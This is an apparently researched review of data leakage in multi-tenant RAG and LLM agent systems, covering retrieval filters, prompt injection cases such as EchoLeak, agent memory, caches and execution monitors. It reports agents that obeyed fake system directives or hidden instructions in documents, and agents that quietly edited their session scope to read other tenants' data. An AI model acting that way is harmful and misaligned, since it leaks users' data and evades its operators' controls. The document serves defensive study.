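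The bookkeeping firm would avoid most of the extra storage by building one index per client. Each invoice belongs to one client, so it is stored only once, and general material such as tax tables can go into a shared index that every search includes. Storage multiplies when each reader has a separate index and the readers' permissions overlap. With one index per *bookkeeper*, for example, the firm would copy Alder's books for everyone on the account. An index per client also suits the task better, because work on Alder needs only Alder's index, whereas a bookkeeper's personal index would mix Alder's records with Birch's.

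### A leak test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing's main experiment, published in May 2026, used three synthetic tenants called finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some deliberate overlap in topics. The experiment compared four configurations, with the agent's loop of model and tool calls running on either the client or the server, and the search running with or without the permission filter.

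Each configuration received 300 legitimate queries, 300 cross-tenant probes (for example, a finance user asking for engineering documents) and 90 prompt injection probes. A probe counted as a leak if it returned any chunk the user was not allowed to see.

| Agent loop | Permission filter | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
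| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

The filter alone accounts for the difference in leaks. Zero leaks in 300 probes is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1% (at 95% confidence), and zero in 90 with a rate of up to about 3%. The filter's design is a better reason than these counts to expect no leaks, because the filter is built from the login and so the wording of a query cannot change it. The choice of model, in this case OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini, also matters little, since the filter acts before the model receives anything.

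The injection probes tried to override instructions, impersonate a role, exploit a supposed debug mode or manipulate the context. Without the filter, they leaked data less often than plain questions did. An attacker needed only to ask a plain question on the right topic. In the paper's threat model, a malicious tenant writes these injections as queries to obtain another tenant's data, so the zero is not evidence about the haulage company's poisoned invoice.

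In another test, Arceo and Narsing used artificial vectors with a similarity of about 0.95 across tenants. Unfiltered searches leaked other tenants' data in 52% of queries. Filtering also raised the share of relevant chunks among the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, because other tenants' near-duplicates no longer took up places. A filter can therefore also improve the answers, provided enough permitted candidates reach it.

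Limiting retrieval to one tenant's data adds about 19 milliseconds to a search. The round trip to the authentication server takes about 14 milliseconds, looking up the tenant's store takes about 5, and evaluating the policy takes less than one. By comparison, the model took 3 to 7 seconds through OpenAI's API and about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware. The filtered configurations had shorter median response times than the unfiltered ones, which the researchers attribute to variation in the outside service's response times.

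### Why 0% on the client's side is still advisory

Leakage with the filter was also 0% when the loop ran on the client's side, but only because every test client called the filtered search, as its developers intended. A compromised client could call an unfiltered search instead, and leakage would then return to the 100% of the unfiltered configuration. The 0% measures only how well the filter separates tenants once a query reaches it, and in this setup the client controls whether a query does.

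Arceo and Narsing therefore run the whole loop on the server, so the client controls what to ask but not how the search runs. This slows the system far more than the filter does. Response times rose by about 3 seconds, and with 25 simultaneous requests the filtered system handled 2.6 queries per second instead of 4.2. The researchers timed complete answers, and expect users to see the first words much sooner if the server streams them. They consider a client-side loop a pragmatic choice where all the tenants trust each other.

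If only reads need protection, it seems simpler to have the server refuse every unfiltered search, wherever the loop runs. A client that skipped its own check would still face the server's. Moving the loop to the server protects more than reads, because a client that runs the loop can also call tools it should not use and carry text from one tenant's session into another's.

### Filtering rows in PostgreSQL

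*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared filtering in application code with filtering in the database, using 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. The first system searched the vectors, looked up the metadata in another table and merged the results in application code. The second did everything in a single PostgreSQL query. Across 1,000 queries, the first system leaked data between tenants in 0.2% of them and the second in none.

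This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 0.2% rate represents only two queries. If two leaks occurred at random among the 2,000 queries, both would be in the split system about a quarter of the time. The leaks also came from simulated bugs in the application's filter, so their rate depends on the simulation's setup and doesn't estimate how often real applications leak.

Budigi and Sirigiri attribute the zero to row-level filtering by the database engine, and write that no application filter can be forgotten. But the query they print has the tenant condition in an ordinary WHERE clause, the part of a query that states which rows to return, so whoever writes the next query can leave it out. With PostgreSQL's row-level security, an administrator attaches the condition to the table, and the database adds it to each query from an ordinary user. Google's *The Private Vault*, a tutorial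 for a personnel chatbot, uses this method so that employees can look up only their own salaries, while managers can see their teams'.

The single query was also faster for searches limited by tenant and category, taking 0.46 milliseconds compared with 1.77 for the split system. Budigi and Sirigiri imitated the split system with separate tables inside PostgreSQL, so a real split system with a separate vector database could be slower or faster. They don't report recall, so it's unclear whether the faster query found the same documents.

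Like almost everyone in the field, Arceo and Narsing tested their own designs, and so did this team. Liu and colleagues had at least some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 of the 118 papers they assessed.

### Wrong and out-of-date permissions

Arceo and Narsing claim zero leakage for every possible query, beyond those they tested, on four assumptions:

- The authentication service maps each login to the correct tenant.
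- Each document receives its ownership label at ingestion, and the label never changes.
- The model may leak anything it receives.
- The vector store faithfully applies the filters that the server sends it.

The assumption about the model is pessimistic, which makes the claim stronger. The other three assumptions are conditions a company has to meet. The experiment used a mock authentication service, so it doesn't test the mapping from logins to tenants. The claim also doesn't cover compromised servers, insiders, anything the model learned in training, or side channels such as differences in query time. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) recovered hidden database records from such timing differences.

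A label that never changes can still be wrong. If a clerk uploads one of Cedar's invoices to Alder's folder, the software labels it "Alder", and the filter then lets anyone who may read Alder's books retrieve it. A leak test that uses the same labels to determine which results are forbidden will miss the mistake, because it will count the invoice as Alder's and report 0%. To find such mistakes, the firm would have to check a sample of labels against the documents, such as by comparing the customer's name on each invoice with its label.

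Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission metadata. They cite work by Thornton in which defences for search that combines vectors with a graph of linked facts remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly wrong. Inferring permissions from the text also leads to errors. In another study they cite, an AI filter that judged what each role may see was correct in 85% of 389 queries and did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter.

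Permissions also go out of date, and how quickly a change takes effect depends on where the system stores them. Suppose the firm takes the bookkeeper off Birch's account. If every chunk has only the label "Birch" and the server looks up her clients at each search, the firm only has to change one entry. If her login token lists her clients, she keeps her access until the token expires or the firm revokes it. If every chunk lists its permitted users, as in Budigi and Sirigiri's query, the firm has to update all of Birch's chunks, and she can still retrieve any that it misses. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes a pipeline that checks document permissions against a separate authorization system, whatever vector database it uses.

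When two systems store copies of the same information, the copies can differ until both are updated. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating the metadata and updating the vector in their split system, and no gap in the single database, which updates both in one transaction. But both of the split system's writes went to one PostgreSQL installation. If a company copies permissions to a separate search service once an hour, the bookkeeper could keep access to Birch for up to an hour after it is revoked.

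Ownership can also change, despite the assumption that it won't. If Cedar bought Birch, the firm would have to relabel Birch's documents or load them again under the new owner. With one index per client, it could point Cedar's searches at Birch's index as well. Removing vectors from a large shared graph is harder, because other vectors may have been reachable only through them. Han and colleagues warn that removing them can force a company to rebuild the whole index.

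## How does data leak when the retrieval filter works?

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has correct labels, current permissions and a filter on every search. The agent then never retrieves a document that the bookkeeper is not allowed to read, but data can still end up in the wrong place. The bookkeeper is allowed to read more than her task needs, so Birch's figures can turn up in work for Alder. One of Alder's own documents may contain instructions that lead the agent to send data to an outsider. The firm's systems also hold copies of the data, and links to it, that a filter on document search does not cover.

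### A valid request for the wrong tenant

Services with many tenants commonly let the caller name a tenant and then check that the caller is entitled to access it. Baig and colleagues call this parameter-mediated authorization. It relies on the assumption, rarely stated by developers, that the calling program's code determines the tenant. If that holds, an attacker would have to change the code or steal a credential to name a different tenant.

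An LLM agent breaks this assumption because text in its context can change which tenant's data it requests. The server accepts a request for Birch whether it was prompted by the bookkeeper or by the small print of an invoice. The more data a user is entitled to see, the more a single injection can reach. If a partner at the firm oversees 40 clients of similar size, an agent working for him on one client can reach 40 times that client's data.

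Baig and colleagues add that testing cannot certify a stochastic deputy like this one. A long run of correct choices puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that failure is impossible.

### Three versions of one tool

To measure the effect of the tenant parameter, they ran 373 trials with an agent that does office work for hotels. Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, which operates the hotel-management system they studied. Each hotel is a tenant. The test user was entitled to three hotels and was working on one of them, and the researchers gave the agent one of three versions of the tools for reading hotel data:

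- With a validated parameter, the agent names a hotel and the server returns data for any hotel the user is entitled to.
- With a prompt rule added, the tool is the same, but a standing instruction forbids retrieving another hotel's data, whoever asks for it.
- With no parameter, the agent cannot name a hotel, and the server takes the hotel from the session.

Some trials were harmless controls. In others, the user made an ordinary business request for a second hotel's figures to prepare a comparison. The rest contained an obvious attack, either a message styled as a privileged system directive or an instruction in a guest's note that the tool returned. A trial counted as a leak if any tool result contained a row from a hotel other than the one in the task. The researchers used the server's log to determine this, rather than the agent's own account of its actions.

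They used eight model configurations from five providers. The table gives the leaks with the validated parameter.

| Model | Plausible request | Fake system directive | Instruction in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
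| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In the 41 trials with a plausible request, the agent tried to read the second hotel's data 26 times, and the server returned it every time. No attempt could have failed, because the server accepts any hotel in the entitlement. Only the attempt rate reflects the models' behaviour, and it differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5 resisted every obvious attack, and its agents quoted the guest's note back and recommended finding out how it got there. But they fetched the second hotel's figures every time the request sounded normal. Several of the agents that did so remarked that the user might not have authorization, and one asked the user to confirm they had it in the same answer that contained the figures.

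It is debatable whether these 26 reads were wrong. The user was entitled to both hotels' data, and a manager may have a good reason to compare them. Baig and colleagues count the reads as leaks because the task concerned one hotel, and they argue that no detector can tell from the wording whether a comparison is legitimate. So the result supports only the claim that the server returns the data whether or not the task justifies it, which is narrower than the word "leak" suggests. At the bookkeeping firm, the damage would come later, if Birch's figures went into the email to Alder's finance manager.

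The results also change with the model version. GPT-5.4 mini followed all 18 fake directives, and the GPT-5.6 models followed none of 15. A company that switches models could therefore get a very different leak rate without changing its own code.

### What the prompt rule and the missing parameter achieved

With the prompt rule, none of the 33 trials with a plausible request leaked data. Baig and colleagues ran these trials only on Claude and GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 had already declined the same request without the rule. The evidence for the rule therefore comes from Claude's 18 trials, in which leaks fell from 18 to none. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate still extends to about 18%. The researchers also did not test the rule on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the two models that had obeyed every fake directive. They note that the rule works only while it is present,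 well worded and not outweighed by a plausible business need.

With the parameter removed, the tool never returned another hotel's data to an agent that asked for it, but data still leaked in 12 of 56 trials with a plausible request. The test setup stored the session's scope where agents with command-line access could change it. Eleven Gemini agents and one GPT-5.4 mini agent changed it, and none told the user. Baig and colleagues' production system instead takes the scope from a signed token, which an agent cannot forge without the identity provider's private key.

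The researchers first suspected that access to a command line explained these leaks. They tested this by running Claude without the parameter, 15 times with a command line and 15 times without one, and found no leaks. Access to the stored scope made the leaks possible, but whether an agent used that access depended on the model.

The two obvious attacks produced no leaks in 108 trials with either the prompt rule or the missing parameter. Baig and colleagues treat this as evidence that the interface withstands such attacks, but the evidence is weak because all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, and neither model had leaked under these attacks with the ordinary parameter.

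Even with the parameter removed, data can also leak between a user's tenants if the server sets the scope to everything the user is entitled to see. Baig and colleagues' formal security goal is that every returned row belongs to *some* tenant the user is entitled to, and they acknowledge that this does not confine a session to the tenant it concerns. In the trials, the session contained a single hotel, so the tool could not reach the other two. Fixing one client per session would protect the bookkeeping firm in the same way.

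### Hostile instructions in a permitted document

The guest's note in these trials belonged to the hotel in the task, so even a perfect filter would have returned it. Gemini followed the note's instruction in 9 of 18 trials, which led only to another read. An agent that can also send data out may do more damage.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case of a data leak in a production system. Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, can read the emails and files that its user can read. An outsider cannot ask Copilot anything but can send the user an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how researchers at Aim Security showed in January 2025 that a single email with hidden instructions could cause Copilot to send confidential information from the user's files and messages to the attacker's server. The user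 only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and did not have to click on anything.

Retrieval scoping would not have stopped this, because the user was allowed to read both the email and the confidential files. The violation was where the data was sent. Microsoft had safeguards both before and after retrieval: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that limited the sites from which the page could load content. The demonstrated attack bypassed all of them.

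Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability record, which marks Copilot as exclusively a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory appeared on 11 June 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a critical severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so when they call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, they mean a working attack on a real product, not a known theft of data.

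*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, which came to light in February 2024 and which Microsoft fixed that July. It too began with an email whose instructions led Copilot to collect sensitive information from the user's inbox, although the user then had to click a link before any data left. Aim Security's demonstration came about six months after that fix. The fix had closed one way out for the data, but Copilot evidently still read outsiders' text and private files together, and its answers could still cause data to leave.

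Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft made two kinds of change after EchoLeak. It now strips certain links and images from incoming external content, and it reportedly added options that keep external communications out of Copilot's context in some situations. These options filter retrieval by who wrote a document, as well as by who may read it. Where they apply, they are a stronger defence than stripping links and images, because the model cannot follow instructions in text it never receives. But they also prevent Copilot from using the excluded emails. The bookkeeping firm, for example, could not realistically exclude the haulage company's invoice, because the task is to check that invoice.

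They also recommend placing tags around external text and present the tags as a hard separation, but the tags are only advisory, like those in *A2AS*.

### When the destination looks legitimate

A list of each client's proper recipients would catch an email to a stranger's address, but not every leak. Willison (2025) discusses an attack that the research group Cato CTRL demonstrated against an MCP server from Atlassian, whose products include support-ticket software. An outsider submits a ticket that contains hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI feature on the ticket, the instructions take effect with the employee's privileges, and internal data ends up in the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

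A check on the recipient would not flag this reply, because a support system is supposed to answer the person who opened the ticket and only the reply's content is forbidden. The bookkeeping agent could face the same problem if it answered suppliers' questions. It could properly tell the haulage company why a payment to it was late, but should not send it Birch's ledger. A check would have to take into account both where a message is going and which records its text came from.

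Another option is to stop hostile documents before they enter the collection, but there is little research on this compared with research on the attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 studies by the point in the process where each attack or defence mainly acts. Of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 described tampering with the collection before any search took place. Only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about defences described ones that act at that point, for example by tracking where content came from. Many of the 42 attacks aim to cause wrong answers rather than leaks, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap.

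Xu and colleagues add that much of the planted text is fluent and fits in with the rest of the collection, while many defences look for text that stands out. The haulage company's invoice would be hard to spot this way because it is a real invoice from a real supplier, with two extra sentences.

### Agent memory

Many agents save notes from one task to use in later ones. After the Alder task, the bookkeeper's agent might save a note that Alder disputes three haulage charges. If a colleague's agent finds this note while working for Cedar, it exposes Alder's information even though the agent retrieved none of Alder's documents. The filter on document search doesn't check saved notes, so the notes need a filter of their own.

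In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested how well MemClaw enforced its access rules. MemClaw is a commercial memory service that some of them built. They set up four teams of six agents within a single tenant. One agent in each team stored two secrets, one for its team and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to obtain all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The rules permitted 28 of these and prohibited 164.

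Each agent searched for a secret by its content and also tried to fetch it by its identifier. Searches returned the secret in 72 of the 164 prohibited cases, or 44%, even though the request included the agent's team as a filter. They also missed it in 4 of the 28 permitted cases. Fetching by identifier returned the secret in all 164 prohibited cases.

The figure of 164 out of 164 looks worse than it is, because the agents used a key that covers the whole tenant by design. The result shows that anyone with such a key and an identifier could read the note, not that the service broke its own rules. To check whether it did, Margalit and colleagues ran a smaller test with keys tied to individual agents. An agent whose trust level should have limited it to its own team's notes fetched a note from another team. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for fetching a note checked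 only that the tenant matched.

The service's developers fixed this the next day. The service now answers a prohibited request as if the note did not exist, so an agent cannot confirm that it does. In a retest, agents at the lower trust level obtained another team's notes in none of 36 attempts, and agents at the higher level, which are allowed to read them, succeeded in all 36. The retest covered only fetching by identifier. In a separate experiment, agents found none of another team's notes in 80 searches, so the 44% for searches probably depends a good deal on the setup.

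While the gap was open, an agent could fetch another team's note if it had the note's identifier. The need for an identifier was poor protection, because identifiers tend to spread through logs, messages and other notes. A filter on search alone often fails in this way because developers see search as the entry point and fetching by identifier as an internal detail.

The study did not test separation between tenants, since all the agents belonged to one tenant. Whether the gap would have mattered to the bookkeeping firm depends on how the firm had set up its account. If it gave each client a separate tenant in the memory service, the tenant check would have applied to Alder, Birch and Cedar. If it had one account and treated each client as a team, the developers' mistake would have affected the boundary between clients, which is the one the firm cares about.

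Memory can also prolong an attack that began in a document. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to affect its later searches, plans or actions. If the agent reads the poisoned haulage invoice on Monday and saves part of it as a note, the instruction could take effect on Thursday during work for Birch. By then the invoice would no longer be in the context, so a filter that checks documents would have nothing to exclude.

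### Joins and graph links

A database query can also reach unfiltered data through a join, which combines rows from two tables, such as bookings and the guests who made them. If the tenant condition applies only to the bookings, the query returns the right bookings along with unfiltered guest records.

This is harmless as long as every link stays within one tenant, but many links in the system that Baig and colleagues audited crossed between tenants. The hotels share a registry of guests, so a returning guest's booking at one hotel may point to a record that another hotel created. About two fifths of the audited relationships between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. The worst crossed in 15.72% of rows, and every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows. The researchers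 conclude that a company has to count the crossings, because it cannot estimate this risk from the names of its tables or from how heavily it uses them.

The 15.72% is the share of rows in which an unfiltered join would return another hotel's record. This is potential exposure rather than an observed leak. Baig and colleagues did not run such a join on the production system, and their software automatically adds the tenant condition to joined tables. Before they introduced this, the audit log named only the main table in a query, so a join could have bypassed the filter without the log showing that the agent had read the joined table.

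Their figure comes from one company whose hotels share a registry. A firm that keeps each client's books apart would probably find fewer crossings, but it might still use one list of suppliers for all clients. If the haulage company's entry in that list includes the rates it charges each client, a query about Alder's invoices could return Cedar's rates. Adding the tenant condition to the joined table prevents this but makes the results somewhat less useful. At the hotels, staff would presumably see some bookings without the guest's details because another hotel had created the guest's record.

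Links cause the same problem in graph RAG. This form of retrieval extracts entities, such as people and companies, from the documents, connects them in a graph, and answers questions partly by following the connections. According to *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (2026), Microsoft's GraphRAG also groups related entities into communities and uses a summary of each community to answer queries.

If the bookkeeping firm built one graph from all its clients' documents, the haulage company would be a single point connected to Alder, Birch and Cedar. A search could start at Alder's invoice, move to the haulage company and continue to Cedar's contract. Checking permission only for the starting document would not prevent this, so the system would have to check at every step. A community summary is harder to filter, because one paragraph about the haulage company's customers might draw on all three clients'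 documents, and the filter can only admit or exclude the whole paragraph. *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that graph RAG may leak less verbatim text but expose more entities and relationships. A bookkeeping client's relationship with a particular company may itself be confidential.

### Summaries, caches and deleted data

Summaries are hard to recognise afterwards because they carry information without its original wording. Liu and colleagues tested a safeguard that prevents a RAG system from copying short runs of text from its sources. No answers contained copied passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The test used one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, so the exact rate may not carry over to other systems.

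The weakness is probably more general. An agent might save the sentence "Cedar pays a tenth less for haulage than Alder does" in a report for Alder. The sentence might not share a phrase with either client's contract, so a filter that looks for copied text would pass it. A permission filter would also pass it if the report's only label were "Alder". To prevent the leak, the label would have to be based on everything the agent had read when it wrote the sentence.

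A cache stores the result of earlier work so the system does not have to repeat it. Suppose the bookkeeper selects Alder and asks for September's haulage costs, and the system stores the answer under the wording of her question. Her colleague then selects Cedar and asks the same thing. The system finds a matching question and returns Alder's costs. The filter has not failed, because the system did not run a search. To prevent this, the system has to store the tenant with the question and return the answer only for that tenant. It also has to discard stored answers when permissions change.

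Baig and colleagues describe a less obvious form of the same mistake. Opening a database connection takes time, so programs often keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If the system attaches the permitted tenants to a connection and doesn't reset them, the next user's queries run with the previous user's permissions. Every query is written correctly, and nothing in the audit trail reveals the leak. They avoid the problem by opening a new connection for every request. They report no case of it happening, but suspect that somebody speeding up a system could easily reintroduce it.

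Deleted data may also remain in an index. Many systems only mark a vector as deleted, which excludes it from search results but leaves it in storage until the company rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chakraborttii and colleagues, who partly reconstructed the original text from such vectors. The overlap between the reconstructed and original text was 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to zero when the system regularly changed its encryption keys. In a test with clinical notes, however, the overlap was only 0.009 even without any protection, because the reconstruction method worked poorly on medical language. A low score in that test is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

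An attacker needs access to the stored index to do this, but the bookkeeper's agent sees only search results. The firm's risk comes mainly from backups and any outside company that hosts the index. If Birch leaves and asks the firm to delete its records, removing them from the search results is not enough.

### Asana's MCP server

A production incident at Asana, which sells project management software, shows how a new path to existing data can weaken the separation between customers. Lyons, writing for The Register, reports that Asana launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from other AI applications. There was no outside attack, but on 4 June Asana discovered a bug in the server. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which said the bug could have exposed information from their accounts "to other Asana MCP users". It said the exposure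 was limited to projects, tasks and similar items within the other user's permissions.

Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. Its public status page described the interruption as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). According to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), Asana also reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect.

Lyons notes that Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error, so the cause could have been a missing tenant condition, a confusion of identities or a cache shared between customers. The reset might point to a problem with stored sessions, but a company would plausibly do the same after any such bug. The extent of the exposure is also uncertain. Asana said only that some customers could have received others' data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes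 that the platform was leaking data for a month, which assumes that some customers did receive others' data and that the bug had been there since the launch.

The notice mentions only users of the MCP server, which suggests that Asana's ordinary interface kept customers' data separate throughout. If so, a leak test on that interface would have found nothing wrong.

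## How does an execution monitor reach a verdict, and what happens to it?

If data is about to leak despite a working retrieval filter, the last chance to stop it is often at a tool call. Suppose the bookkeeper asked the agent only to send a summary to Alder's finance manager. The agent compares Alder's September invoices with the payments, then requests an email to the haulage company that contains a short query about a disputed charge and has Alder's complete ledger attached. Small print in the company's invoice led the model to write this call.

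The haulage company is on the list of Alder's proper recipients, so checking that list would not stop this email. The ledger belongs to Alder, and the bookkeeper may read it. The only problem is the combination of this file, this recipient and this task.

### What a monitor can observe

Depending on its place in the harness, a monitor receives some or all of the following.

| Input | Content in this case | Who can influence it |
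|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The email tool | The model, which picks from the firm's list |
| Arguments | Recipient, message and attachment | The model, and anyone whose text it has read |
| User's request | Check the invoices and email a summary to the finance manager | The bookkeeper |
| Earlier calls | Reading invoices, payments and the ledger | The model, and anyone whose text it has read |
| Earlier results | The documents themselves, including the small print | Suppliers and other outsiders |
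| Agent's reasoning | Its explanation for attaching the ledger | The model, and anyone whose text it has read |
| Result of the call | Confirmation that the email has gone | The email system |

A monitor can tell little from the tool name, because sending email is part of the agent's job. It can see from the arguments that a ledger is going to a supplier, and from the request that nobody asked for this. It can also use facts from outside the conversation, such as the login, the client the bookkeeper selected and the contact list.

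Earlier results would show the monitor where the idea of attaching the ledger came from, but they would also put the haulage company's text into its input. That text might mislead an LLM, though it makes no difference to a rule that compares a recipient with a list. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts exposure to an attacker's text, along with the price of the extra tokens, as a drawback of giving a monitor more context. Four of the five versions tested also withheld the agent's reasoning, so that a misleading explanation could not sway the monitor.

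Even the proposed call can carry misleading text. The email to the haulage company could contain the sentence "the bookkeeper has approved this attachment".

### Rules, classifiers and LLM judges

Monitors reach a verdict in three main ways, which many systems combine.

| | Fixed rules | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can decide | Whether a value is on a list or within a limit, or text matches a pattern | Whether text resembles the examples in its training | Whether a call fits a request in ordinary language |
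| Speed | About a millisecond | Usually one pass through a small model | A full model call, often a second or more |
| Typical errors | Cases nobody wrote a rule for | Harmful actions in harmless-looking text | False alarms, misread requests and manipulation through its input |

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate is an example of a monitor that uses fixed rules. It refuses any tool that its policy does not list. It then compares arguments such as an account number with lists of permitted values, checks that any payment is within a limit, and requires a key that keeps the same action from running twice. It denies any call that fails a check or causes an error. People have to write the lists without using any model's output. If the bookkeeping firm let an agent compile Alder's contacts from incoming mail, an outsider could get onto the list by writing to the firm.

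ScopeGate allowed none of 48 unauthorized calls that used tricks such as lookalike characters, and it let through all 10 harmless calls in a separate test. The tests also exposed a bug in an earlier version, which shows that an exact rule can still fail through a programming mistake. An amount of "NaN" (not a number) had passed the payment limit, because checking whether NaN exceeds a limit always returns false.

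To stop the haulage email, the firm would need a rule against sending ledgers to anyone but the client's own staff. The rule is easy to write, but someone has to think of it first.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) takes the opposite approach and looks for signs of danger. Its 170 rules cover risks such as destructive commands and exposed passwords. Before applying them, the system rewrites disguised commands into plainer forms. It also looks for seven suspicious sequences, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it out. At the bookkeeping firm, reading a ledger and then sending an email is routine, so a sequence rule broad enough to catch the haulage email would probably flag a lot of legitimate work.

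The core of these rules is meant to run in under a millisecond on a laptop. The rules gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang had labelled, and in 96.7% of 630 further scenarios. But whenever one of the 630 exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The 96.7% was therefore achieved by rules partly fitted to the test, as Yang acknowledges.

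A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. A well-known one is Llama Guard, a small language model fine-tuned to sort text into categories of harmful content. Yang objects that it moderates content without considering what an action does. Its verdict on a command that erases a disk depends on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the erasure is irreversible. It would probably pass the haulage email, which is polite and contains nothing offensive. The firm could train a classifier on its own emails, but it may have few examples of improper ones.

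An LLM judge can compare the call with the bookkeeper's own words, but it is slower and costs money for every call it checks. Yang's system therefore uses one only when its rules return a warning or a review verdict. If the judge and the rules disagree, the system applies the stricter verdict, so an attacker who fools the judge cannot override a rule's stricter verdict. But when no rule matches, the system allows the call by default without consulting the judge. The haulage email could easily go out this way. The firm would have to change the default to "review" for the judge to examine it.

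### What a judge needs to know

Caldwell and colleagues at the security company dreadnode measured how much context an LLM judge needs. They used penetration-testing agents, which attack a client's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. The same scan can be legitimate on one server and a crime on another, depending on what the client has authorized.

The researchers ran agents based on five models on tasks whose most direct solution crossed a limit stated in the user's request. The 100 runs contained 4,897 tool calls. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call with access to the history up to that point, and a majority vote decided each label. About 380 calls (7.7%) were violations. Eight judge models then classified each call under five conditions.

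In the first condition, each judge received the proposed call and a static policy, which contained general rules that were the same for every task. The median detection rate was 0.005, or about two of the 380 violations. When the judges also received the user's request, their detection rates rose to between 0.60 and 0.94. The table gives the rates for four of the judges.

| Judge | Policy only | Plus the request | Plus earlier calls | Whole transcript |
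|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.016 | 0.942 | 0.860 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.249 | 0.865 | 0.761 | 0.630 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.808 | 0.428 | 0.436 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.000 | 0.788 | 0.872 | 0.862 |

This result follows partly from the design. The testers judged each call against limits that appeared only in the request, so a judge without the request could only guess. The experiment doesn't show that static policies are useless. The bookkeeping firm can write "never send one client's data to another" into a policy because this rule applies to every task, but it cannot list in advance which files each future request will require. A monitor needs the request in some form to check limits of that kind, which favours monitors that can read context.

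However, the detection rate fell for at least six of the eight judges when they also received the earlier calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged far fewer calls, and a larger share of its flags were correct, but it missed more than half of the violations. Perhaps a call looks more normal after a series of similar ones. GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, benefited from the history.

Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2 where cost matters, giving it the request and earlier calls. They recommend Claude Opus 4.8 where a missed violation would be very serious, giving it only the request. GLM-5.2 costs $3.22 per thousand calls in this setup, and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $4.20. In a thousand calls with 77 violations, GLM-5.2 would catch about 67 and raise about 66 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.8 would catch about 73 and raise about 115 false alarms.

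False alarms would make up a larger share of flags at a firm whose agents rarely go out of scope. If only 8 calls in a thousand were violations and GLM-5.2 made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 7 of them and raise about 71 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven would be a real violation.

The experts were unanimous on 88% of the calls. Their F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, averaged 0.78 when each expert was compared with the majority of their colleagues, and the lowest was 0.63. The best judge, GLM-5.2, scored 0.66.

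Caldwell and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their tasks tempted the agents to make improper calls but contained no text planted to mislead the judges into approving them. Detection rates could be lower against a supplier who writes for the judge as well as the agent. A judge that receives the request but not the documents gives such a supplier less opportunity to influence it. But because this judge has no history, an agent could try variations of a rejected call until the judge accepted one.

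### Tracing data without an LLM

A monitor can also use the history of a run without giving it to an LLM. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records where text came from. When the agent reads a file, the software stores the file's path and fingerprints of 12-character stretches of its text. Before a later call, it compares these records with the parts of the call that carry data out. If they match and the operator's policy forbids sending data from that source to that destination, it denies the call. It could recognise the attached ledger by its path, even though the call contains only the file's name.

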